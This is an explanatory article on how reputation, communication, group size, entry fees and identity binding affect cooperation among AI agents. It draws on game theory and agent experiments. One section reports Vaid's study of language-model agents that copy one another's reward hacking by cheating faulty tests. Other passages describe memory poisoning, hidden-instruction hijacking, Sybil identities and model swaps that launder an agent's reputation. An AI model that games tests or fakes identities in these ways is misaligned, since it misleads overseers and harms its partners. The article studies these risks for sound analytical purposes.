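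Software agents can interact very quickly, which lets partner recognition work in larger populations. If every agent interacts ten times as often in the same period, recognition can support a population about ten times as large. This does not help an agent that exists for only a single task.

### Punishing everyone for one defection

In 1992, the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that a large group can sustain cooperation even if its members cannot recognise one another. Under a strategy called contagion, each agent cooperates until it sees a defection and from then on defects against everyone. The victim of a defection defects against its next partner, that partner does the same, and eventually nobody will cooperate with the original defector.

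The number of defecting agents nearly doubles each round at first, so among 10,000 agents a defection reaches almost everyone in roughly 17 rounds. At δ = 0.99, an agent that starts defecting in the running game would gain about 12 from partners that were still cooperating, then lose about 88 once they defected too. Recognition alone could not deter that agent at the same δ. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this theory, gives the general condition that (1 − δ) log N must be small.

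Contagion has a weakness even when everyone is rational. An agent that sees a defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, because defecting too would speed up the collapse of cooperation. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solves this by making the punishment milder, for instance by letting a public random signal occasionally restart cooperation. With these restarts, cooperation also survives a small number of mistakes. However, Wolitzky points out that this holds for a group of fixed size as mistakes become very rare, but not if the group grows while the error rate stays the same.

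An agent that always defects does more damage than occasional mistakes, because it sets off contagion in the first round and again after every restart. Ellison recognised this problem and doubted that everyone in a large population would be rational. If each agent has a 1% chance of always defecting, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such agents. For a group of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

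### Why patience does not rescue an anonymous crowd

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no strategy, even a less drastic one, can tolerate a few bad agents in a large anonymous group, however patient its members are. Uncertainty about the number of bad agents destroys cooperation, even if that number is a small share of the population.

Suppose a group contains 100 bad agents and an ordinary agent considers behaving exactly like one of them. Everyone else would then see what they would see with 101 bad agents, so the agent will hold back only if the group cooperates noticeably less with 101 defectors than with 100. In the running game, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 more than mutual defection, while mutual cooperation earns each agent only 1 more. Each additional defector would therefore have to reduce the gains from cooperation by about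 half. A group that reacted this strongly would have almost no cooperation left by the time it had 100 bad agents, but if it reacted less strongly, ordinary agents would do better by defecting.

We can calculate Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound for the running game, where the payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for full cooperation. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being bad, ordinary agents can average at most 1.74 in a group of 100, 1.25 in a group of 1,000 and 1.08 in a group of 10,000.

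If everyone knew there were exactly 100 bad agents, a 101st defector would stand out. Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), suggests, but does not prove, that sufficiently patient agents could then cooperate. Operators of an open network of AI agents are unlikely to know the exact number.

### Splitting into smaller groups

A smaller group is less likely to contain a bad agent, but its members have fewer partners to trade with. In the same draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate the group size that best balances these two effects for very patient, anonymous agents that use contagion. They assume that opportunities to trade grow in proportion to the group's size. If ε is the chance that an agent is bad, the best size is about 1/ε, which is 100 agents when ε is 1%.

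| Group size | Chance that no member is bad | Size × chance (relative benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 61% | 30 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3 |

Even at the size that gives the highest average profit, a group is more likely to fail than to succeed, because the larger gains from success make up for the extra risk. An owner should choose a smaller group if they care more about reliability than about average profit, or if their agent would benefit little from a hundredth partner.

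Contagion is unforgiving, and better strategies would allow somewhat larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky estimate that the ideal size in the running game would be 2/ε, or 200, with the best strategies that work for any number of bad agents. They conjecture, but have not proved, that such strategies exist. Either way, the best size depends on how common bad agents are, so screening that halves ε allows groups twice as large.

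This reason for local trust differs from the usual one, which is that people cooperate only with those they will soon meet again. Here, even agents that care about the distant future as much as the present do better in small groups.

### Names help only if agents can talk

Agents that can recognise each other can punish a defector without punishing everyone else. In a large population, however, strangers to the defector have to do most of the punishing, and they need to know whom to punish.

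*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that agents cannot learn this quickly enough from actions alone. In each round, an agent learns only whether its partner cooperated, so the number of rounds it needs to keep track of N agents grows in proportion to N. If (1 − δ)N is large, a punishment that far in the future carries too little weight to deter anyone. The 2021 proof rules out cooperation in moderately large groups, a case the 2020 draft had left open because it proved that cooperation fails only for large (1 − δ)√N.

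Cooperation would fail in a large enough population even if each agent could also see the latest action of ten randomly chosen others every round, because it would still know little about its next partner. A record of the partner itself is far more useful. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that cooperation is possible in a population of any size if agents see their current partner's standing before they act. Seller ratings work this way, but somebody has to collect and publish them.

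Agents don't need a central record if they can talk to each other. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, each agent keeps a blacklist of agents that it believes have defected against an ordinary partner. Before every game, the two partners exchange lists and add each other's entries to their own. They then defect against anyone on their list and cooperate with everyone else. News of a defection spreads as fast as it does under contagion, but it includes the offender's name, so agents punish only the offender. The scheme works when (1 − δ) log N is small. No scheme that passes news between pairs of agents can do much better, because the number of agents that have heard the news can at most double each round.

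The table gives the three quantities for δ = 0.99, using natural logarithms.

| Number of agents (N) | (1 − δ)N | (1 − δ)√N | (1 − δ) log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.14 |

These numbers show how quickly the problem grows, but they don't give the exact point at which cooperation fails. The theorems describe what happens as a quantity becomes very large or very small, and that point also depends on the payoffs and the share of bad agents. The growth rates still differ greatly, since going from 100 agents to a million multiplies the first quantity by 10,000 and the last by only three.

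However, the 2020 version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Communication and Community Enforcement* shows that the messages must be long enough to hold the reputations of a sizeable share of the population. People would struggle to recite such a list before every deal, but software could send it easily, since one good-or-bad mark for each of a million agents takes up 125 kilobytes. A language-model agent wouldn't have to read the list, because it could use a program to look up its next partner.

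Lies are a more serious obstacle than length. In the simple scheme, an ordinary agent has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, because its reports about others don't affect how they treat it. Bad agents might want to lie, and Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that the strategies they propose may stop being the best choice if bad agents can say whatever they like. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, two liars did limited damage, partly because the other agents could compare the gossip with their own experience. But in a population of 10,000, an agent will have dealt with almost no one on the list.

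The scheme also needs a rule for which agents to list. If every defection counted, agents that refused to help a listed defector would be listed too, as happens under image scoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest listing only agents that defect while their partner cooperates. This solves the problem as long as everyone sees the moves correctly and a listed agent cannot return under a new name.

### When one action affects the whole group

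When agents meet in pairs, they can use a blacklist to punish a defector without hurting others, but in a game that many agents play at once, withholding help hurts everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web crawlers gathering training data for AI. The crawlers competed for downloads, overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline. A well-behaved crawler that retaliated by downloading more would have made the overload worse.

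Suppose ten agents play a public goods game with 1 unit each, and every contributed unit returns 0.5 to each of the ten. Each agent gets 5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A free rider among nine contributors gets 5.5, while each contributor gets 4.5.

The agents could agree to stop contributing as soon as anybody free rides. This deters ordinary agents, but a single bad agent reduces everyone's payoff to 1. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, cooperation survives in 96% of groups of 4, 53% of groups of 64 and 8% of groups of 256.

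The agents could also tolerate one free rider and stop contributing only when a second appears. This works well if the group contains exactly one bad agent, because any further free riding would end the contributions. If the group contains no bad agents, an ordinary agent can free ride and gain 0.5 a round without ending the contributions. If it contains two, contributions still stop. The rule therefore works only when the number of free riders it tolerates equals the number of bad agents, which nobody knows in advance.

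Rewarding contributors may not be enough to solve this. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, find that large populations cannot provide a public good voluntarily if some agents never contribute, even if the group can pay individual contributors. The result covers games in which never contributing secures more than the population's average payoff.

### Language models in groups of 4 and 64

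Willis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in many-player games. Having a model choose a move every round is slow and expensive in large groups, so they had the models write strategies in advance and turn each one into a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that put the group first. This produced 9,216 programs, which the researchers could run in groups of up to 256.

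The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, the pool doubled. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, agents harvested a shared resource that regrew only if they left enough of it. After each round, a program learned how many agents had cooperated but not which ones.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction type of users who had earned more. The table shows the result after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

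| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with group-first instructions, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with group-first instructions, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some of them happened to contain only group-first agents. Those groups earned so much that other users copied them. If half of all users give group-first instructions, about one in 16 random groups of 4 consists entirely of such agents, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64. Nearly every large group is therefore a mixture, in which selfish agents earn more than the others.

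Part of the difference in the public goods game comes from its payoffs. Because the pool was doubled whatever the group size, a contributor got back half of its unit in a group of 4 but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. The larger groups therefore had a stronger incentive to free ride as well as more members. This difference in incentives cannot explain the results in the collective-risk game, where the benefit to each agent did not shrink as the group grew.

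Even when every program had group-first instructions, Gemini's programs reached only about 50% welfare in the resource game in groups of 64. Gemini's group-first strategies were more cautious than those of the other models. In the public goods game, they came closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round. This rule protects an agent from exploitation in a group of four, but in a large group somebody nearly always defects, so an agent following a similar rule would rarely cooperate.

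The agents in the experiment had no names, could not communicate and could not fine or exclude anyone, so the results do not show whether the tools discussed here would fail. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of agents need reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do, but they did not test any of these.

### A large population is not the same as a large group

Willis and colleagues varied the group size in a population of 512. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the population size with groups of six and got a more encouraging result.

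In their game, each of six agents starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100% across games. A fair share of the 120 is 20 units per agent. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, played the game with copies of themselves and with each other.

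Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least won, and groups reached the target less often. Under the game's rules, everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever contributes least always has the highest expected payoff. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, agents could also copy members of more successful groups, and a model that contributed exactly its fair share won when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high.

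So a large population doesn't have to lead to defection if agents interact in small groups and successful groups serve as examples for others. But even in groups of six, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make the whole group miss the target if all the others had contributed exactly their fair share. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach it.

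The models were also poor at enforcing cooperation. When all five partners were scripted never to contribute, the group could not reach its target, but every model still contributed something. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. This generosity keeps a group cooperating if one member makes a mistake, but it gives a free rider no reason to start contributing.

### Bad behaviour can spread between neighbours

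Local punishment relies on agents seeing what their neighbours do, but an agent that sees a neighbour break a rule may copy the neighbour instead of punishing it. In Son and colleagues' networks of learning agents, defection rose when shortcuts brought distant agents closer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that language-model agents also copy one another's cheating.

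Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents could submit honest work that failed, report the fault, or break their instructions by cheating to pass. The experiment shows how rule-breaking spreads through a population, although it is not a social dilemma like the ones above, because one agent's cheating does not lower its teammates' payoffs.

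Vaid built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design, and 64 others were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose to 30% within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

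Population size alone did not cause this. In teams of 256 whose agents could see no earlier work, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. In the networks, every agent followed the rule when it moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment without networks, however, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

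Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat in the record as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method that gets past the test. A public record of offences is supposed to help agents avoid offenders, but it could therefore also teach them how to offend. A record that names the offender and the broken rule but leaves out the method might avoid this, though Vaid did not test it.

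Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A population that includes such agents has some protection, especially if they warn others. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two.

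Warnings were much less effective when agents could see that a cheat had succeeded. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no such mark. Gossip about an offence is therefore likely to work best if it reaches the offender's neighbours before they see the offence rewarded.

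## What goes wrong when agents are anonymous or can change their names?

A warning about an offender helps an agent only if it can tell that the warning applies to its current partner, which it can't do if agents have no names. If agents have to keep their pseudonyms, others can link today's behaviour to last week's without knowing who owns the agent. But an agent that can replace its pseudonym at will can choose whether to keep its record. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that people usually escape accountability online because their identities are disposable, and that anonymity itself is rarely the cause.

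### Strangers who cannot tell each other apart

*Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) compared the effects of names, nameless records and fines. The experiment put 160 students into groups of four. Every round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector got 30 and their partner got 5. After each round, there was a 0.95 probability of another. Each student played five of these repeated games, each with people they had not played with before.

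| What players could see or do | Cooperation | Share of the possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| See their partner's move, no names | 59.5% | 60% |
| See everyone's past moves, no names | 58.6% | 59% |
| See their partner's move, no names, and pay 5 to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% | 65% |
| See everyone's past moves, with an ID for each player | 81.5% | 82% |

In theory, all four versions allowed full cooperation. Even without names or records, the threat that defection will spread is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of four with these payoffs if δ is above 0.44.

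Records without names made no difference. Players could see that somebody had defected, but not whether it was their current partner. They could have responded by defecting against everyone, as contagion requires, but they reacted mainly to defections they had suffered themselves.

Adding IDs to the records raised cooperation by 23 percentage points. Camera and Casari see this as support for institutions that track reputations, such as credit histories. But their analysis points more towards partner recognition, because players mostly punished those who had cheated them and tended to disregard what a partner had done to others. In a group of four, a player meets the same person every third round on average, so personal experience builds up quickly. Players in larger groups would have to rely more on the records that these players tended to disregard.

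Fines worked without names because a player could impose one before the pair split up. Cooperators fined 58% of the partners who defected against them. Of the cooperators who imposed a fine, 76% cooperated in the next round, compared with 47% of those who did not. People who chose to fine may have been more cooperative to begin with. But a fine also punishes the defector, whereas a player who retaliates by defecting in the next round punishes someone else two times out of three. The fines used up much of what they gained, so this version achieved only 65% of the possible gains.

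The small size of the groups, which had four players each, probably explains much of the nearly 60% cooperation rate among anonymous strangers. In anonymous groups of 14, the rate was only 23.6%. Those players had just one game to learn in, but the groups of four cooperated 55% of the time even in their first two games. The lower rate in the larger groups fits the theorem that large anonymous groups cannot sustain cooperation if a few members are bad.

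### Being seen in Clean Up

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison in Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only while somebody cleans the river. In one version, each of the five players had their own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the other, a player's four companions looked alike and the player saw only their own bar. The researchers had 120 people play both versions and trained 120 reinforcement-learning agents for each. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same experiment, reports the averages.

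| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: group score | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| Learning agents: group score | 604 | 339 |
| Learning agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |

The game's settings differed for people and agents, so only the comparisons within each row are meaningful. People cleaned 15% less and earned 20% less when they were anonymous, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect on people when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. Among both people and agents, identifiable groups also took turns at the river more regularly, and groups that took turns earned more.

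The researchers built a concern for reputation into the agents instead of having them learn its benefits. They penalized each agent for cleaning less than the group's average and, much less heavily, for cleaning more. In the anonymous version, they added noise to what each agent saw of the others' cleaning, which weakened this built-in motive because an agent could no longer tell reliably whether it was falling behind. Hughes and colleagues expect that anonymity would not affect agents with other built-in motives, such as a dislike of unequal rewards, because those motives don't depend on who did what.

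The experiment removed names and contribution bars at the same time for the human participants, so we cannot separate their effects. Camera and Casari's results suggest that the bars would have helped little without the names.

### Coming back as a newcomer

Players in these experiments could not change their names, but agents on an open network often can. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that identities are essentially free when each is just a cryptographic key. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, recount the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. Each time a group found her out, she joined another with a new story.

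Friedman and Resnick analyse whitewashing in a large population that plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each payoff is 1 less than in the running game, which changes none of the comparisons. Everyone can look up the full record of every name. In each round, some agents leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate with everyone except those that broke the rule in the previous round. As with tit-for-tat, an agent gains nothing by defecting as long as it has at least an even chance of still being there in the next round.

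If agents can freely change their names, this rule fails. A defector returns under a new name, its next partner cooperates with it as it would with any newcomer, and the defector can defect again. It earns 3 every round, while honest agents earn 2 or less.

An agent with a worse record than a newcomer's can always change its name and become a newcomer. The most it can lose from a bad reputation is therefore the difference between how others treat members in good standing and how they treat newcomers. If they treat both equally well, a bad reputation carries no penalty. For reputation to deter cheating, newcomers must be treated worse, including the honest ones, who can't be told apart from returning cheats.

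### How badly newcomers must fare

Friedman and Resnick call this poor treatment of newcomers "paying dues". In their scheme, a newcomer cooperates in its first round, but an established member may defect against it. A public random signal determines the rounds in which established members collect these dues. After one round, the newcomer counts as established.

Suppose one agent in ten leaves each round, so agents stay for ten rounds on average. An established agent that defects gains 1. If it returns under a new name in a round when dues are collected, it has a 90% chance of meeting an established agent, which defects against it, so it gets 0 instead of 2. Otherwise it meets another newcomer and gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have taken as an established agent. Its average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. It has only a 90% chance of still being there, so the expected loss is 1.71. Collecting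 dues in 1/1.71 of rounds, or about 58%, is therefore just enough to cancel the gain of 1.

An honest newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first round on average. It gets half of that back later by exploiting newcomers in turn. No agent gets the other half, because a defection that takes 2 from the newcomer gives the established agent only 1. The table shows the results of Friedman and Resnick's formulas for shorter and longer stays.

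| Average stay | Rounds in which dues are collected | Net loss per agent over its stay | Share of the gains from cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 0.53 | 5% |
| 4 rounds | 76% | 0.57 | 14% |

If agents stay for fewer than about 2.6 rounds on average, one round of dues is too little even if established members always collect it. Dues therefore suit a community with long-standing members better than agents that each exist for one task.

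Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better than dues in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes. For instance, a group could mistreat newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected. But with many agents, somebody defects by mistake in nearly every round, so newcomers would almost always be mistreated anyway. Starting newcomers on small deals is more wasteful than dues, because no other agent gains what the newcomers lose.

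Traders in some markets impose their own form of dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay sellers may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers at once. When people trade playing cards by post, the newcomer sends first and hopes the other person will reciprocate.

The agents in Chen's experiments gave newcomers far less than established members. This was hard on honest newcomers, but it would have made whitewashing unattractive. Ng and Shen's market gave newcomers a perfect score, so any defector with a damaged score could have improved it by registering again. Chen's agents also never forgave an offender, which is risky where agents can change names freely, because an offender that cannot make amends has a strong reason to take a new name.

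### One party with many names

A whitewasher uses one name after another, while in a Sybil attack one party uses many names at the same time and passes them off as independent parties. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on networks of computers that rely on one another without a central operator.

A Sybil attack, in which one agent creates many identities, defeats any system that counts each identity as a separate agent. If a seller cheats 20 buyers and all of them complain, it can add 1,000 favourable ratings from invented customers and still show 98% approval. Similarly, if five honest agents vote to exclude a cheater, the cheater can create five more identities and control six of the eleven votes. Combining several observers' reports doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces errors only if the observers are independent of each other.

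Manipulating reputations can be extremely cheap for AI agents. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies x402, a payment system AI agents use to buy online services, typically for about one cent. It cites an estimate that manipulating the median reputation score in active marketplaces costs $0.0027. If a marketplace ranks providers by their number of customers, a provider can raise its rank by creating wallets that buy from it. Because the provider is paying itself, it loses only the network fees.

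Requiring existing members to vouch for new ones does not stop an agent from using many identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build clean histories until the agent looks like a widely trusted business. Douceur proves that if a network accepts anyone for whom *q* members vouch, an attacker that gets *q* identities accepted can add as many more as it likes.

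A network could try to limit fake identities by making each identity solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 members. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can reuse its computers to create any number of identities, one after another. Douceur concludes that a large network without a central authority to certify identities cannot realistically prevent one attacker from posing as many members.

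Dues, the worse treatment newcomers must accept at first, don't reliably stop an attacker with many identities either. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers meet partners at random. But where agents choose their partners, an attacker's identities can spend their first rounds with one another and lose nothing overall. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, calls a waiting period a weak barrier against patient attackers, since a program can create thousands of identities and let them all wait at once.

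### Charging for a name

An entry fee can replace dues. In the example with an average stay of ten rounds, a defector has a 90% chance of needing a new name, so a fee of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, cancels its gain of 1. Members can then trust newcomers from the start. The fee wastes nothing in itself if the operator pays it out to members, although Friedman and Resnick warn that some might then stay just to collect the payments.

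The fee has to cover everything an agent can gain before its name becomes worthless. If a bad record takes five rounds to show, the fee must be above 5. An agent can also build up a good record and then exploit it, an attack that *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls oscillation. If the final fraud brings in 50, only a fee of about 56 would deter it.

Fees that high keep honest agents out. Even at 1.11, an agent that needs only one deal would stay away, because mutual cooperation earns it just 1 more than mutual defection. Differences in wealth make this worse. To deter an owner to whom money matters a hundredth as much, the fee would have to be 111, which would keep out an ordinary agent that gains only 10 from ten rounds of cooperation.

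A fee that prevents whitewashing may be too low to prevent a Sybil attack. In the voting example, the cheater's five extra identities cost 5.6 in total. If their votes keep the cheater in the group and the other members keep cooperating with it, the cheater earns 1 more per round than an honest member and recovers the fees in six rounds.

A deposit is easier on honest agents than an entry fee because they get it back when they leave, though it still shuts out those that can't spare the money in the meantime. In the running game, a deposit just above 1 is enough if every defector loses it, or just above 2 if half of them do. However, a deposit requires a central authority to decide who defected, which an entry fee doesn't. It also does little against identities that exist only to praise their owner, unless agents can lose their deposits for false praise.

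### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer names that their owners cannot replace. An issuer checks each applicant's real identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person in each community. Members cooperate with certified newcomers and defect against anyone without a certificate. A certified defector cannot start over under a new name, so the mild rule for permanent names works again and newcomers pay neither dues nor fees. Limiting each person to one pseudonym also prevents Sybil attacks, as long as people don't lend or sell their identities.

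A technique called a blind signature lets the issuer sign a pseudonym without seeing it, so the issuer doesn't have to learn whose it is. This is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the certificate. The applicant then opens the envelope and has a signed certificate. The issuer can still guess whose pseudonym it is if it appears right after somebody applied, so applicants should wait for a random time before using theirs.

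The size of the community a pseudonym covers also affects privacy. If one pseudonym covers all online auctions, a cheat's bad record follows them to every auction site. If it covers the whole internet, it also links a person's posts in a support group for alcoholics to their business dealings. Smaller communities keep these activities separate but give a cheat more places to start again.

This remedy is also the least open, because it excludes anyone who cannot or will not prove who they are. Ford and Strauss suggest replacing the identity check with "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee receives one pseudonym, but these still exclude people who can't attend. With AI agents, the limit cannot simply be one agent per person, since an owner may have good reasons to run several. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore proposes tying each agent to a human so that others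 can see which agents are tied to the same one.

### Ratings that ignore strangers

Ramji and colleagues try to avoid fees and identity checks by restricting which payments count as evidence. Their system, Anduin, calculates ratings separately for each buyer. A payment to an unfamiliar provider counts only if the payer has also paid a provider that the buyer already uses. Fake customers can therefore affect the ratings only after spending real money at an honest provider. The best version also limits each customer's influence according to how much it spent there.

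Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks based on the records of 813 buyers. Raising a fake provider's rating cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard rule that recommends what similar customers bought. They did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so the company has an interest in making this market look safe. Typical payments are tiny, so 20% may be a small sum. For a buyer that has spent $10, it is $2, and a fraud that brings in more than that would still be profitable.

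Anduin also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A buyer sees no rating for a new provider until the provider gets a customer who also buys from a business the buyer knows. A new buyer sees no ratings at all because it has not yet paid anyone.

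## What would give an AI agent an identity that a reputation can attach to?

The operator of an AI agent, the person or company that runs it, can copy the agent, replace its model, erase its memory or rewrite its instructions while its name and ratings stay the same. A rule that stops the agent from changing its name does not prevent this. By contrast, a person who cheats today will have the same body tomorrow, and mostly the same memories and habits.

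One name can also cover many agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which is the agent as it runs for one user, with its own memory, tools and history. Two instances of the same agent can behave differently, so one instance's rating may be a poor guide to the other.

### A good record and a new model

Suppose a seller's agent has cooperated in all of its first 100 deals in the running game, and its partners cooperate with any agent that has cooperated at least 90% of the time. The operator then swaps in a cheaper model that always defects. After 11 defections, the agent has still cooperated in 100 of 111 deals, just over 90%. The new model can therefore exploit 12 partners before the others start to refuse, gaining 1 each time. A longer record of cooperation would let it exploit more partners. After 1,000 cooperative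 deals, it could exploit 112.

The record still has some value. It shows that the operator kept an honest agent in service for 100 deals, and any instructions and tools the operator left in place may restrain the new model too. But it contains no evidence about the new model itself, and Affonso's tests showed that cooperation can differ a lot even between models from one company.

It is also unclear who bears the punishment when partners finally refuse to deal with this name. The old model did nothing wrong and is no longer in use. The new model loses later payoffs but may not remember cheating. The operator loses income if it still needs the name. If the operator brings the honest model back, partners will keep refusing a model that never cheated them.

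### The case for giving up on reputation

In May 2026, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argued that problems like these make reputation unsuitable for governing language-model agents. They describe reputation as a feedback loop, in which an agent's record affects how others treat it and their treatment affects what it does next. The loop works only if the agent persists, its past predicts its future, a new name is expensive and penalties affect its behaviour. Hu and colleagues give four reasons why language-model agents fail these conditions:

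- An agent is an assembly of model, instructions, tools, memory and connecting software, and its operator can replace any of these parts.
- Its character is a role that a new prompt can change and that can drift during an ordinary conversation.
- Its weights stay fixed while it works, and its memory is a separate store that others can erase or falsify. In one attack that they cite, ordinary queries were enough to plant false memories, with a success rate of 98.2%.
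- Copying or replacing it costs almost nothing.

They call the model swap in the example "config-swap laundering". Whitewashing is their second kind of laundering. In the third, an attacker clones a trusted agent, modifies the clone and profits from its resemblance to the original. An agent can also complete thousands of tiny deals within hours to build a record for one large fraud. An honest agent's record can become dangerous too if somebody hijacks the agent with instructions hidden in text it reads, because its partners still trust it.

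Hu and colleagues then examine the four usual justifications for punishment. Deterrence fails because the threat disappears when the agent's context is reset. Retribution makes no sense if the agent cannot suffer. Removing the offender achieves little when an identical copy can start within seconds. Rehabilitation fails because the agent learns nothing from being punished, and retraining is a technical procedure that the operator carries out.

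They would therefore replace reputation with rules built into the protocol, the shared technical standard through which agents interact. Cryptography would tie an agent's name to its exact configuration, and any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared limits and restrict or shut it down if it exceeded them.

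Their argument about names is hard to dispute, but their argument about punishment requires more than the theory of reputation does. That theory requires only that the prospect of a loss change an agent's choice, as it did for two reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments. The agent does not have to suffer. A reminder in the prompt can replace memory, but only while the operator leaves it there.

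An agent can have a record without acting identically every time. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity technology, points out that the same prompt can lead to materially different actions, so nobody can identify an agent by its behaviour. But a partner mostly needs to know how often the agent cooperates, even though that doesn't determine what it will do in the next round.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose also keeps part of what they reject, because an agent whose reputation resets when its configuration changes still has a reputation until then. It is difficult to decide which changes should trigger a reset. If a new memory does, an agent that remembers its deals loses its reputation after each one. If only a new model does, the operator can rewrite the agent's instructions without affecting its reputation.

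### Attaching the record to someone who can respond

A reputation can attach to an agent's operator instead of its software, so that a bad record harms somebody who can remember it and change the agent. This requires a link between agent and operator, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. A service checks the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The identity can stay private if a trusted intermediary holds it and discloses it only when needed, for example for a legal claim. But the intermediary's records can leak, and people who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing.

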